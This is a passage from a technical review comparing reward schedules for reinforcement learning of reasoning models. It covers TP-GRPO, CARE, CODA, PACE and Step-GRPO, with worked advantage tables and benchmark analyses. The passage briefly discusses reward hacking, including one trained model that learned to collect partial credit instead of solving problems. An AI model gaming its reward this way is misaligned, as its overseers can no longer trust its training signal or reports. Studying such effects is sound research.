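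Failed solutions need a different procedure because their corrections may also be wrong. The judge compares the long reasoning with the short write-up and marks the steps that appear in both. These steps led to a wrong answer, so they must contain an error somewhere, and TP-GRPO treats all of them as flawed. It treats the remaining steps as uncertain. He et al. acknowledge that this penalizes some correct steps, but it means the judge doesn't have to locate the error.

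### Merging steps into thoughts

The program then joins neighbouring steps that have the same label into one unit, which He and colleagues call a thought. A correct solution alternates between correct and incorrect thoughts, and a failed one between reasoning that the write-up used and reasoning that it didn't. Each thought except the last gets one process reward, at its end, while the last gets only the solution's ordinary GRPO advantage.

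Merging matters because TP-GRPO credits each token with all the rewards from that point on, as *DeepSeekMath* did. The table shows the process credit in the average-speed example if correct units earn +1 and incorrect units −1:

| Unit of reward | Step 1 | Step 2 (wrong) | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Each thought | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

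When every step earns a reward, step 3, which builds on the mistake, gets more credit than the correct final step. The accumulated penalties from a long run of wrong steps can also outweigh the reward for a correct step before them. Merging prevents both problems and removes the incentive to pad a solution with easy steps, since ten correct steps in a row earn no more than one.

### The reward rule and its two propositions

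In a correct solution, each correct thought earns +r and each incorrect thought earns −r, where

r = α · p

Here p is the group success rate and α is a constant, which He and colleagues set to 1. If A is the solution's GRPO advantage, a correct solution with two wrong turns gets these rewards:

| | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Correct (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the thought | +r | −r | +r | −r | A |
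| Advantage of its tokens | A | A − r | A | A − r | A |

The process rewards from any correct thought to the end sum to A, because the positive and negative ones are equal in number and cancel. The sum from a wrong turn is A − r, because it includes one extra −r. Neither sum depends on the number of wrong turns.

For a failed solution, A is negative, and the rule uses A itself as the process reward. Reasoning that the write-up used earns A, and unused reasoning earns −A, which is positive and cancels the outcome penalty:

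| | Unused | Used | Unused | Used (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the thought | −A | A | −A | A |
| Advantage of its tokens | 0 | A | 0 | A |

He and colleagues state these results as two propositions:

- In a correct solution, correct thoughts keep the outcome advantage A, and wrong turns get A − αp.
- In a failed solution, used thoughts keep the outcome advantage A, and unused thoughts get zero.

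Both assume that the last thought has the expected label. If the judge fails to match the end of a failed solution to its write-up, the sums become 2A for used thoughts and A for unused ones. This should be rare, because the judge is instructed to match the last step if that step states the final answer.

The propositions also imply a limit on reward hacking. A correct thought never gets more reward than it would from the outcome reward alone, so the policy can't gain by producing extra correct thoughts.

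This rule is better for self-correction than marking everything after the first error as wrong. When a policy makes a mistake in a solution that eventually succeeds, tokens that build on the mistake get A − r, while tokens that correct it get A. Training therefore favours correcting mistakes early, and a long correction doesn't accumulate penalties.

TP-GRPO protects trial and error by not penalizing abandoned reasoning, but in a failed solution this can give a mistake a higher advantage than the repair that replaced it. Suppose the policy repairs the average-speed mistake but then divides 120 by 3 and gets 30. The write-up uses the repaired method, so its correct steps get the full negative advantage, while the original mistake gets zero. GRPO would have given both the same negative advantage.

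### Hard problems and easy problems

With α = 1 and groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Correct solutions | Correct solution, correct thought | Correct solution, wrong turn | Failed solution, used reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.52 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +1.48 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | +0.15 | −1.29 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −0.17 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −0.50 | −2.65 |
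| 8 | 0 | −1.00 | none in group |

(These figures assume that the outcome reward depends only on the answer. He and colleagues also reward the required format, which makes no difference if every solution in the group follows it.)

On a problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts, a wrong turn in the successful solution loses only 5% of its positive advantage. On a problem that the policy always solves, a wrong turn has an advantage of −1. The advantage of a wrong turn in a correct solution changes sign where √((1 − p)/p) = p, or p³ + p = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.68. This threshold would be exactly 0.5 with α = 2 and about 0.85 with α = 0.5. Within correct solutions, training therefore still reinforces trial and error on hard problems but discourages it on easy ones.

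TP-GRPO differs most from GRPO when all eight solutions in a group are correct, because GRPO then provides no training signal. If a policy always tries a failing approach first and then recovers, TP-GRPO penalizes the failed start every time. *HaPRL* (2026), a method for training agents that search through images, also keeps a training signal in all-correct groups. It multiplies the outcome reward by a score for the quality of the search, so a correct answer earns more if the agent found good evidence for it.

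Neither method learns from a group in which every solution fails. In TP-GRPO, p and A are both zero, so all the rewards are zero. TP-GRPO therefore avoids discouraging exploration on the hardest problems, but it doesn't help the policy find its first success there. VPPO can still reward a correct opening when every solution in the group fails.

The positive figures in the table don't mean that a wrong turn becomes more common whenever p is below 0.68. They cover only correct solutions, and mistakes also appear in failed ones. Suppose that a certain wrong turn lowers the chance of success, and that half the failed solutions containing it use it in their answer. Its average advantage might then be:

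| Group success rate | Success rate with the wrong turn | GRPO | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5% | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 30% | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 87.5% | 70% | −0.53 | −0.74 |

In this example, TP-GRPO penalizes mistakes less than GRPO on hard problems and more on easy ones, as He and colleagues intended. But on the hardest problem, the penalty is milder almost entirely because TP-GRPO doesn't penalize abandoned reasoning in failed solutions. The scheduled penalty changes the average for that problem by less than 0.01. Replacing it with a constant penalty of 1 would give an average of −0.10, still much milder than GRPO's.

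GRPO's normalization also contributes, because a rare success gets such a large advantage that a penalty of up to 1 can't cancel it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a related effect in Qwen3-8B. Groups with few correct answers tended to come from harder questions, and the correct answers in those groups looked more like output from the model's thinking mode, where it reasons at length. GRPO therefore gave its largest positive weights to answers that looked more deliberate. This is an association between difficulty and style, since the advantage depends only on how many answers are correct.

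The schedule sets a separate penalty for each problem, but the same network solves all of them. If training teaches the policy to try fewer approaches on easy problems, it may also try fewer on hard ones, where the scheduled penalty is close to zero. Testing this would require measuring wrong turns and repairs separately by difficulty, before and after training.

### Results against GRPO

He and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and compared each with their own GRPO run:

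| Benchmark | 1.5B, start | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, TP-GRPO | 7B, start | 7B, GRPO | 7B, TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.5% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 36.7% | 38.0% | 43.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.9% | 64.5% | 64.0% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 | 82.8% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 43.3% | 43.7% | 43.9% | 55.1% | 56.4% | 57.0% |
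| Average | 48.06% | 49.64% | 50.10% | 63.80% | 65.34% | 67.23% |
| Updates | – | 850 | 140 | – | 400 | 214 |

TP-GRPO finished slightly ahead after far fewer updates. It led by 0.46 points with the smaller model and 1.89 points with the larger one. More than half of the 1.89 points comes from the 2025 AIME, where TP-GRPO gave eight more correct answers out of 150.

Small changes to the method can move the smaller model's score by more than its lead over GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, the model scored 25.6% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, compared with 24.6% for the GRPO run. With Qwen3-4B as the judge it scored 24.6%, and with Gemma-3-12B it scored 23.3%. Drawing new solutions every 25 updates instead of every 50 gave 24.0%. He and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is noise.

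They also used benchmark results to choose which stage of training to report. A later version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on the 2024 AIME but improved little on the 2025 competition, so they picked the one from step 140. Choosing among noisy results tends to exaggerate performance, and a lead of 0.46 points is small enough for that to matter. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by using the first evaluation after each run had used up its budget.

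The training settings also differed. GRPO was trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model (coefficient 0.04) because it had collapsed without one, while TP-GRPO was trained without the penalty. TP-GRPO may have been more stable, or its training may have stopped before it could collapse. The penalty could have slowed GRPO's progress, which makes the comparison of updates less reliable.

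TP-GRPO's training schedule also put it at a disadvantage. To keep its processors busy, it samples and judges enough solutions for 50 updates before training on them, so the later updates use text from an outdated policy. GRPO did worse when He and colleagues trained it on the same schedule. It averaged 39.2% on the three competition benchmarks after 950 updates, compared with 40.9% for TP-GRPO after 140. The process reward looks more useful in this comparison than in the main one.

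### Which part of the method helps?

The original experiments don't isolate the schedule. They remove the process rewards from correct solutions or from failed ones, but never keep the rewards while holding their strength constant. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Process rewards | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and failed solutions | 33.1% | 25.6% | 140 |
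| Correct solutions only | 32.0% | 22.3% | 90 |
| Failed solutions only | 30.0% | 25.0% | 58 |

The schedule applies only to correct solutions. Giving process rewards only to correct solutions improved the 2024 AIME score but left the 2025 score about where it began (22.5%). Giving them only to failed solutions worked better on the 2025 exam, which was harder. This is consistent with the view that not penalizing abandoned reasoning is important. But the three versions were trained for different numbers of updates, which may explain some of the gap.

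He and colleagues tested the schedule in a revised version of the paper, published at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Smarter Not Harder*. The new comparisons also remove the merging of steps, and replace the search for admitted mistakes with a judge that rates steps directly:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-GRPO | 33.1% | 25.6% | 64.0% | 40.9% |
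| Constant weight of 1 | 32.7% | 22.9% | 63.5% | 39.7% |
| One reward per step | 31.7% | 22.3% | 62.2% | 38.7% |
| Direct judging | 31.0% | 23.5% | 63.9% | 39.5% |
| GRPO, 850 updates | 32.7% | 24.6% | 64.5% | 40.6% |

Only the full method has a higher average than GRPO, so each part may be necessary. The schedule added 1.2 points to the average. About three quarters of that gain came from the 2025 AIME, where the difference was 13 correct answers out of 480. Merging steps added 2.2 points. According to *Smarter Not Harder*, rewarding every step separately makes the advantages vary much more and reflect the correctness of the tokens much less.

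This comparison changes the average strength of the penalty as well as its schedule. A constant weight of 1 is stronger than α · p on every problem except those the policy always solves, so the schedule may have done better because its penalty was weaker. A constant weight of about 0.5 would be a better control. In groups of eight, the two rules give a wrong turn's advantage opposite signs only when exactly five solutions are correct. With a constant weight of 1, the advantage changes sign at p = 0.5 and is still +1.65 on a problem solved once in eight attempts.

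The selection of training data may be as important as the reward. TP-GRPO discards every solution that doesn't receive a process reward. The last thought in a solution never receives one, and a correct solution in which the judge finds no mistake has only one thought, so it is discarded. The correct solutions that remain should therefore all include a mistake and a repair. The program also skips correct solutions with fewer than 4,096 characters of reasoning, failed solutions with very short write-ups, and any solution that hit the length limit.

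Because of this filter, direct solutions get no reinforcement, while reflective steps in repaired solutions keep their positive advantage whenever the group also contains failures. The filter alone might help preserve self-correction. Training GRPO with outcome rewards on the same selected solutions would show how much the filter contributes, but He and colleagues do not report such a run.

The evidence for the judging procedure is more encouraging. Across the four benchmarks other than Olympiad Bench, the trained model averaged 51.6% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 51.3% with Qwen3-4B and 51.1% with Gemma-3-12B. These judges differ widely in reasoning ability, scoring 65.6%, 55.9% and 40.9% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. When the judge rated steps directly, weaker judges lowered the results, and with Gemma the trained model no longer beat its starting point. Finding an admitted mistake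 seems to require less ability than checking every step. But He and colleagues still describe the judging as unstable, and GRPO without any judge also averaged 51.1% on the same four benchmarks.

### How efficient is the method?

TP-GRPO's main selling point is efficiency, which He and colleagues define as

efficiency = (gain in average accuracy / number of training solutions) × 100,000

For the smaller model, GRPO gained 1.58 points from 34,000 solutions, or 4.65 points per 100,000 solutions. TP-GRPO gained 2.04 points from 5,600 solutions, or 36.43 per 100,000. For the larger model, GRPO gained 9.6 points per 100,000 solutions and TP-GRPO gained 40.07.

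This measure favours short runs, because accuracy usually rises fastest at the beginning. DeepScaleR, an openly released model trained with outcome rewards from the same starting point, gained 8.7 points, more than four times as much as TP-GRPO, but its efficiency is below 0.49 because its developers used far more data. The measure can't show whether TP-GRPO would have stayed efficient long enough to reach the same accuracy. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown continued gains from longer training.

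The measure also counts only the solutions used for updates. TP-GRPO discards some solutions after generating and judging them, and the total excludes both these solutions and all of the judging.

By a rough estimate, judging 5,600 solutions takes more computation than the entire GRPO run. Arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so Qwen3-32B needs about 20 times as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Judging also requires at least two passes over each solution, one to divide it into steps and another to label them. Judging all 5,600 therefore takes at least as much arithmetic as generating about 224,000 solutions with the policy. If generating a solution takes one unit, checking its drift from the starting model another, and training on it three, the entire GRPO run took about 170,000 units.

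By this rough estimate, TP-GRPO used more computation than GRPO in the main 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, even without counting the judge's output or the discarded solutions. The difference in time may be smaller, since GPUs process existing text much faster than they generate new text. With a smaller judge, TP-GRPO could use less computation than GRPO. Qwen3-4B needs about an eighth of the arithmetic, and the policy trained with it was still 0.2 points ahead of GRPO on the four benchmarks. A comparison that counts all generated tokens, including discarded samples, as Singh and colleagues do, would show how much TP-GRPO saves.

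### What happened to self-correction?

He and colleagues designed TP-GRPO partly to protect self-correction, but they don't measure whether it does, and higher accuracy alone can't show that it does. No independent replication appears to have tested this either.

The paper's appendix compares solutions from the trained models. On a problem that requires writing 2024 as a sum of powers of two, the smaller model makes an arithmetic error and answers 54 when trained with GRPO, but correctly answers 55 when trained with TP-GRPO. He and colleagues present this as TP-GRPO correcting GRPO's error. In the excerpt, however, the TP-GRPO model gets the sum right the first time, so it avoids the mistake instead of repairing it. It does start by factoring 2024 into primes, then drops that approach as unhelpful.

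While counting the divisors of 2025 that are multiples of 25, the larger model first lists too many, then notices the mistake and gives the correct number, five. The model trained with GRPO gets the same problem wrong and ends by stating that it sees no mistakes in its reasoning. Self-correction therefore did not disappear completely during 214 updates with TP-GRPO, but one solution can't show whether it became more or less common.

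## Other competence schedules, and why they disagree

TP-GRPO's step penalty is close to zero on hard problems and strongest on easy ones. In *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes a schedule that seems to do the opposite, because its dense reward applies only to hard problems. The team trained a model to carry out tasks on a phone by calling tools, such as one that adds a calendar entry. Its reward rule, competence-aware reward-and-advantage engineering (CARE), depends on the group success rate p:

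p below p_low: R = s + λ₁ · progress

p from p_low up to p_high: R = s

p at p_high or above: R = s − λ₂ · cost

Here s is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Progress measures how much of the task the policy has verifiably done, and cost measures how much reasoning and tool use it needed. The policy therefore learns from partial success on tasks it rarely completes, from success alone on tasks it sometimes completes, and from both success and efficiency on tasks it nearly always completes. Each group follows the rule for its own success rate, so all three rules can apply within one training step. A language model resets the thresholds and weights at regular intervals, within fixed limits, guided mainly by results on held-out tasks.

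A small group gives only a rough estimate of competence. Suppose p_low is 0.25 and each group has eight solutions. A task that the policy completes 20% of the time will have fewer than two successes in about half its groups, so it will keep switching between the progress reward and the outcome reward.

The researchers compared CARE with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 27-billion-parameter model in four training environments. Accuracy was about the same, but CARE's outputs were 32.5% shorter by the end. These are smoothed results on training tasks. The researchers did not test the progress reward separately from the rest of CARE, so there is no direct evidence that it helped on hard tasks. The finished model scored 71.9% on a benchmark of phone tasks, up from 67.2%, but that gain also includes an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

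### Why the schedules differ on hard problems

Both schedules penalize waste when the policy usually succeeds, so they disagree only about hard problems:

| Group success rate | TP-GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No process reward | Rewards progress |
| Low | Slight penalty for wrong turns | Rewards progress |
| Middle | Moderate penalty for wrong turns | Outcome reward only |
| High | Large penalty for wrong turns | Penalty for cost |

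TP-GRPO uses step rewards to penalize mistakes, which are unavoidable on hard problems, while CARE uses step rewards to distinguish between failed attempts, which matters most when no attempt succeeds.

CARE adds progress to the reward for the whole solution, so every token in that solution gets the same advantage. It can favour a solution that got further, but unlike TP-GRPO, it can't single out a step where the solution went wrong.

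The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. In phone tasks, a program can often check progress directly, for example by looking for a new calendar entry. In mathematics, a judge must assess an unfinished argument, and it is probably least reliable on the hardest problems. Giving step rewards the most weight on hard problems is therefore safer for phone tasks than for mathematics. The closest mathematical equivalent in the experiments above is VPPO, which rewards the correct opening of a failed solution but depends on a detector that often misplaces the first error.

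A single rule can combine both ideas. Suppose a task has three subgoals: find a flight time in an email, add it to the calendar and send it to a friend. An invented reward might be

R = s + 0.3(1 − p) · g − 0.3p · w

where g is the share of subgoals complete at the end and w is the share of steps that were wasted. The rewards would be:

| Solution | p = 0.125 | p = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no wasted steps | 1.26 | 1.04 |
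| Success, a quarter of steps wasted | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| Failure, two subgoals complete, a quarter of steps wasted | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Failure, no subgoals complete, no wasted steps | 0 | 0 |

On the hard task, a detour lowers the reward by only 0.01, and partial success earns a clear reward. On the easy task, the same detour lowers the reward by 0.07. As the last two rows show, an attempt at the easy task that achieves nothing scores higher than one that completes two subgoals after a detour. Penalizing waste only in successful solutions would fix this flaw.

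The combination protects self-correction only if progress depends on what the policy has achieved by the end, not on how many mistakes it made on the way. If a step scorer lowers the progress score after each mistake, the rule discourages trial and error most on hard problems, which TP-GRPO is designed to avoid. A failed solution must also receive less reward than a successful one. Otherwise the policy may learn to collect partial credit instead of solving the problem, as one of the models trained by Clay and colleagues did.

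### Length penalties that grow with the success rate

A length penalty also discourages trial and error, even though it doesn't score individual steps. A solution that includes a mistake and its correction is usually longer than one that goes straight to the answer, so it loses more reward. Several methods therefore reduce the penalty on problems that the policy rarely solves.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, penalize length on easy problems and reward it on hard ones. If ℓ is a solution's length relative to the rest of its group, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

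R = s · (1 + (0.2h − 0.2e) · ℓ)

where h = max(0, (0.25 − p)/0.25) and e = max(0, (p − 0.75)/0.25). Between success rates of 25% and 75%, both h and e are zero and only the outcome counts, much as in CARE. Because s multiplies everything, a failed solution earns nothing however long it is. CODA therefore can't help a policy find its first success.

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use a smooth curve without thresholds:

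R = s − (1 − cos(πp/2)) · ℓ

Here ℓ is 0 for the shortest solution in the group and 1 for the longest. During the first 100 updates, PACE also has a frozen copy of the original model write the opening of each solution. The length of this opening starts at 512 tokens and gradually falls to zero. This keeps the length penalty from removing useful early steps.

*Apriel-Reasoner* penalizes only solutions that come close to the length limit. If ℓ rises from 0 to 1 over the last stretch before the limit, the rewards are

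correct solution: R = 1 − p · ℓ

incorrect solution: R = −ℓ

A solution that hits the limit without finishing always gets the full penalty, so a long attempt at a hard problem gets a small penalty only if it succeeds.

The table shows the weight on ℓ at different success rates. Each method defines ℓ differently, so the table is better for comparing the shapes of the schedules than their strengths.

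| Method | p = 0.125 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.875 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, correct solutions | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| PACE, all solutions | −0.02 | −0.29 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Apriel-Reasoner, correct solutions | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −1.00 |

All three papers include a comparison with a fixed length penalty. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy and average length in tokens were:

| Method | No length penalty | Fixed penalty | Success-scaled penalty |
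|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, 8 billion parameters | 22.1% (7,389) | 20.8% (6,247) | 22.9% (7,275) |
| PACE, 7 billion parameters | 38.6% (12,977) | 31.6% (6,538) | 39.4% (5,849) |
| Apriel-Reasoner, 15 billion parameters | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |

(The first column shows a model trained with GRPO for CODA, and the model before reinforcement learning for the other two.)

In each case, the fixed penalty lowered accuracy and the success-scaled penalty avoided the loss. The size of the benefit is less certain, because CODA's lead over the fixed penalty is five correct answers out of 240. Across its eight benchmarks, CODA averaged 65.6% with 2,982 tokens, the fixed penalty 64.4% with 2,773, and GRPO 65.5% with 3,546. Most of the reduction in length came from easy problems. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, average length fell from 812 tokens to 203 with no loss of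 accuracy.

Scaling the penalty by difficulty isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues also tested ASRR, an earlier method that penalizes length more on easier questions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ASRR scored only 18.8% on the 2025 AIME, lower than the fixed penalty. Doubling CODA's penalty weight to 0.4 noticeably reduced accuracy during training. The size of the bonus for long solutions seems less important, since changing it within a reasonable range made little difference. Extending the bonus to incorrect solutions made outputs much longer but no more accurate.

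PACE shows the largest effect, and its ablation is fairly well controlled because the fixed-penalty version kept the protected openings. Without difficulty scaling, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 93.1% to 80.2% on MATH500, although solution length barely changed. When Feng and colleagues removed both the scaling and the protected openings, accuracy on MATH500 was 96% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 7% at the hardest. But PACE's penalty weight never exceeds 1. If the fixed penalty also had a weight of 1, it was stronger than PACE's on every problem that the policy didn't always solve, so some of the benefit may come from a weaker penalty rather than from the schedule.

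The comparison in *Apriel-Reasoner* changes only the penalty and includes two training runs for each version. The success-scaled penalty also improved accuracy on a programming benchmark from 67.7% to 70.8%. On the AIME problems that the model with the fixed penalty found hardest, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%, and solutions became longer. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the researchers chose the hardest problems using the fixed-penalty model's results, so the group probably includes problems on which that model did badly by chance.

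#### Reflection under these penalties

CODA preserved more reflective language than a fixed penalty did, and did not broadly suppress it on hard problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, 93.8% of CODA's solutions contained at least one reflective phrase, compared with 94.6% for GRPO, 89.8% for the fixed penalty and 86.9% for ASRR. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the models repaired their errors.

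Under PACE, reflection became less common even on hard problems. A language model sorted the reasoning on the same two competitions into four kinds of behaviour. During training, reflection fell from 18.5% to 13.6% of the reasoning and verification from 14.0% to 9.8%, while steps that moved the solution forward rose from 61.5% to 72.5%. Solutions became less than half as long, so if these shares are roughly proportional to length, the total amount of reflection fell by about two thirds. Accuracy did not fall, which supports the researchers' view that most of the lost reflection was redundant. But the drop in reflection also shows that the policy's behaviour on hard problems can change even when the penalty on them is mild, possibly because habits learned on easy problems carry over.

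### How normalization can undo a schedule

A schedule changes the reward, but the policy learns from the advantage. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the weight that the schedule has just set. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* shows this for a group in which every solution succeeds. Each reward is then R = 1 − λ₂e, where e is the solution's cost. If ē is the average cost and σₑ its standard deviation, the rewards have a mean of 1 − λ₂ē and a standard deviation of λ₂σₑ. The advantage is

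A = −λ₂(e − ē) / (λ₂σₑ) = −(e − ē) / σₑ

Because the weight λ₂ has canceled out, a solution whose cost is one standard deviation above average gets an advantage of −1 whether λ₂ is 0.1 or 0.001. (The tiny constant that programs add to the denominator matters only when λ₂ is extremely small.) A slightly wasteful success on an easy task therefore gets the same penalty as a failure in a group split evenly between successes and failures.

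CARE prevents this by setting a minimum for the denominator when p is at or above p_high. The minimum is the standard deviation that success and failure alone would produce at the threshold, √(p_high(1 − p_high)). When p_high is 0.8, the minimum is 0.4. If λ₂ is 0.1 and the costs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the rewards in an all-correct group have a standard deviation of 0.02. Dividing by 0.4 instead of 0.02 reduces the typical advantage from about 1 to 0.05.

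The problem is worst when a group goes from nearly all correct to all correct. The table shows how much advantage a solution loses if its cost is one standard deviation higher, assuming that cost is unrelated to success:

| Correct solutions out of eight | Standard GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Under standard GRPO, one more success makes the pressure to save tokens more than 16 times stronger. The Alibaba team's experiment supports the correction, since removing it made outputs even shorter but caused training accuracy to level off well below that of full CARE.

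In CARE's rule for hard tasks, λ₁ likewise cancels when every solution in a group fails, and the minimum denominator doesn't apply there. This gives the policy a strong signal where it has no successes to learn from, but small errors in measuring progress also get full weight.

With a fixed length penalty, cancellation in all-failed groups is more harmful. The rewards there differ only because of length, so GRPO strongly favours the shortest failures. On the hardest problems, the policy learns to end its attempts sooner, which may be one reason fixed penalties do so much damage on them. PACE avoids this because its weight is exactly zero when p is zero. A small positive weight would not be enough, since normalization would restore it to full strength. Apriel-Reasoner keeps the full penalty on failed solutions, but it also uses DAPO's filter, which should discard most all-failed groups.

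PACE doesn't prevent cancellation at the other end of the scale. This matters little with its usual settings, because the penalty's weight is meant to be high on easy problems. But lowering the maximum weight to make the penalty milder would not affect all-correct groups.

Designers can also avoid the problem by changing where the schedule enters the calculation. CODA subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In an all-correct group, a solution one standard deviation longer than average gets an advantage of about −0.05, close to the figure for CARE. TP-GRPO adds its step penalty after normalization, so the penalty keeps its intended size.

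Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, divide by the number of correct solutions instead. They point out that the standard deviation is the same for one success in eight as for seven, so it treats a hard problem and an easy one alike. Their method gives a correct solution a reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest correct solution so far for that problem, and 0.5 if it is longer. Suppose that half the correct solutions in a group of eight are short:

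| Correct solutions | Short and correct | Long and correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.41 | +0.16 | −0.09 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −0.03 | none in group |

Training therefore encourages long correct solutions on the hard problem and mildly discourages them on the easy one. The length target also adapts to each problem, tightening only after the policy finds a shorter correct solution. But the target never loosens, so one unusually short success could make it too strict.

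The results are mixed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by the number of correct solutions gave 82.2% accuracy on MATH500, versus 77.4% when dividing by the standard deviation, and solutions were shorter. On the harder 2024 AIME, accuracy was lower, at 28.8% versus 35.4%, and average length fell from 8,696 to 5,350 tokens. Bian and colleagues intended the change to protect accuracy on hard problems, but in this test it mainly made solutions shorter.

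### Schedules that follow training time

A simpler schedule changes the reward as training goes on, without measuring how well the policy handles each problem. The falling entropy target in Entrocraft is one example. This kind of schedule avoids the noise of estimating competence from a few solutions, but it assumes that the policy improves at a predictable rate and needs the same treatment on every problem.

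Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocPO*, use such a schedule to train a model that converts images of text, tables and formulas into structured text. The original reward M lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the output matches a reference. The program raises it to a power that grows with the training step t:

R = M^γ, where γ = 1 + 8(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The constant τ controls how fast the schedule moves. Late in training, most outputs are nearly correct and have similar scores, so the larger power helps separate them. Scores of 0.98 and 0.96 differ by 0.02 at first, but by 0.14 when γ is 9. The schedule depends partly on performance, because it speeds up when recent rewards vary more.

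On table recognition, the schedule scored 93.0, compared with 91.7 for the unchanged reward and 91.9 to 92.3 for three fixed powers. Without the adjustment for varying rewards, it scored 92.7. Changing the power over time seems to help a little. The result doesn't carry over directly to reasoning models with an outcome reward, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. It could apply to graded rewards, but late in training a high power would also shrink the partial credit for problems the policy still does poorly on.

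*CARE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares scheduling by time with scheduling by competence more directly. The method, which is unrelated to Alibaba's despite the name, trains a model to answer questions about videos. It keeps a moving average of the policy's success rate over all problems and uses it to divide training into four stages, with boundaries at 65%, 70% and 75%. Correct answers earn a bonus that grows with the length of the reasoning in the first two stages and shrinks with length in the last two.

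When the researchers replaced these boundaries with four stages of equal duration, scores fell on all six benchmarks. On VideoMMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, the score fell from 50.2 to 44.1. They got 48.3 with no length schedule, so a badly timed schedule can be worse than none.

The version with equal stages may have done worse because it forced the policy to spend a quarter of training in the last and strictest stage. With the original method, the training reward for accuracy levelled off near 0.70. If the moving average did too, the policy never reached the 75% needed for that stage. But the version with equal stages also ignored each group's success rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from timing.

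A moving average describes the policy's general level, not its ability on a particular problem. Liu and colleagues also adjust for each group's success rate, but in the later stages they do so in the opposite direction from PACE. Ignoring a smaller adjustment, the length coefficient in the last stage goes from −3.0 for a group that always succeeds to −3.5 for one that almost never does, so the pressure to be brief is slightly greater on hard problems. The trained model still reasoned longer on harder questions, perhaps because they need more reasoning to answer correctly.

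### When the process reward stays fixed

Many dense rewards have no schedule and use a fixed step scorer. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* (AAAI 2026) that this often leads to reward hacking, because the scorer doesn't adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five ways of combining step scores into one reward for the whole solution. Three were fixed formulas that took the lowest, average or highest score. The other two used an attention formula, which weights each step according to the scores of all the steps.

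Solutions kept getting longer during training with the fixed formulas, but with the attention formulas they became shorter in the last third of the run and final accuracy was higher. Taking the highest score barely improved accuracy, probably because one good step was enough to earn a high reward. The researchers also warn that taking the lowest score can overemphasize detours, a weakness that PURE's minimum rule shares.

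The experiment provides only limited support for changing a process reward during training. Li and colleagues call their formula dynamic because the weights vary between solutions, but neither the formula nor the scorer changes as the policy learns, and the formula doesn't use the success rate. The attention formula also penalizes length by dividing the reward by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.72. For the same step scores, a solution with 20 steps earns about a third less than one with five. That penalty could explain much of the difference in length.
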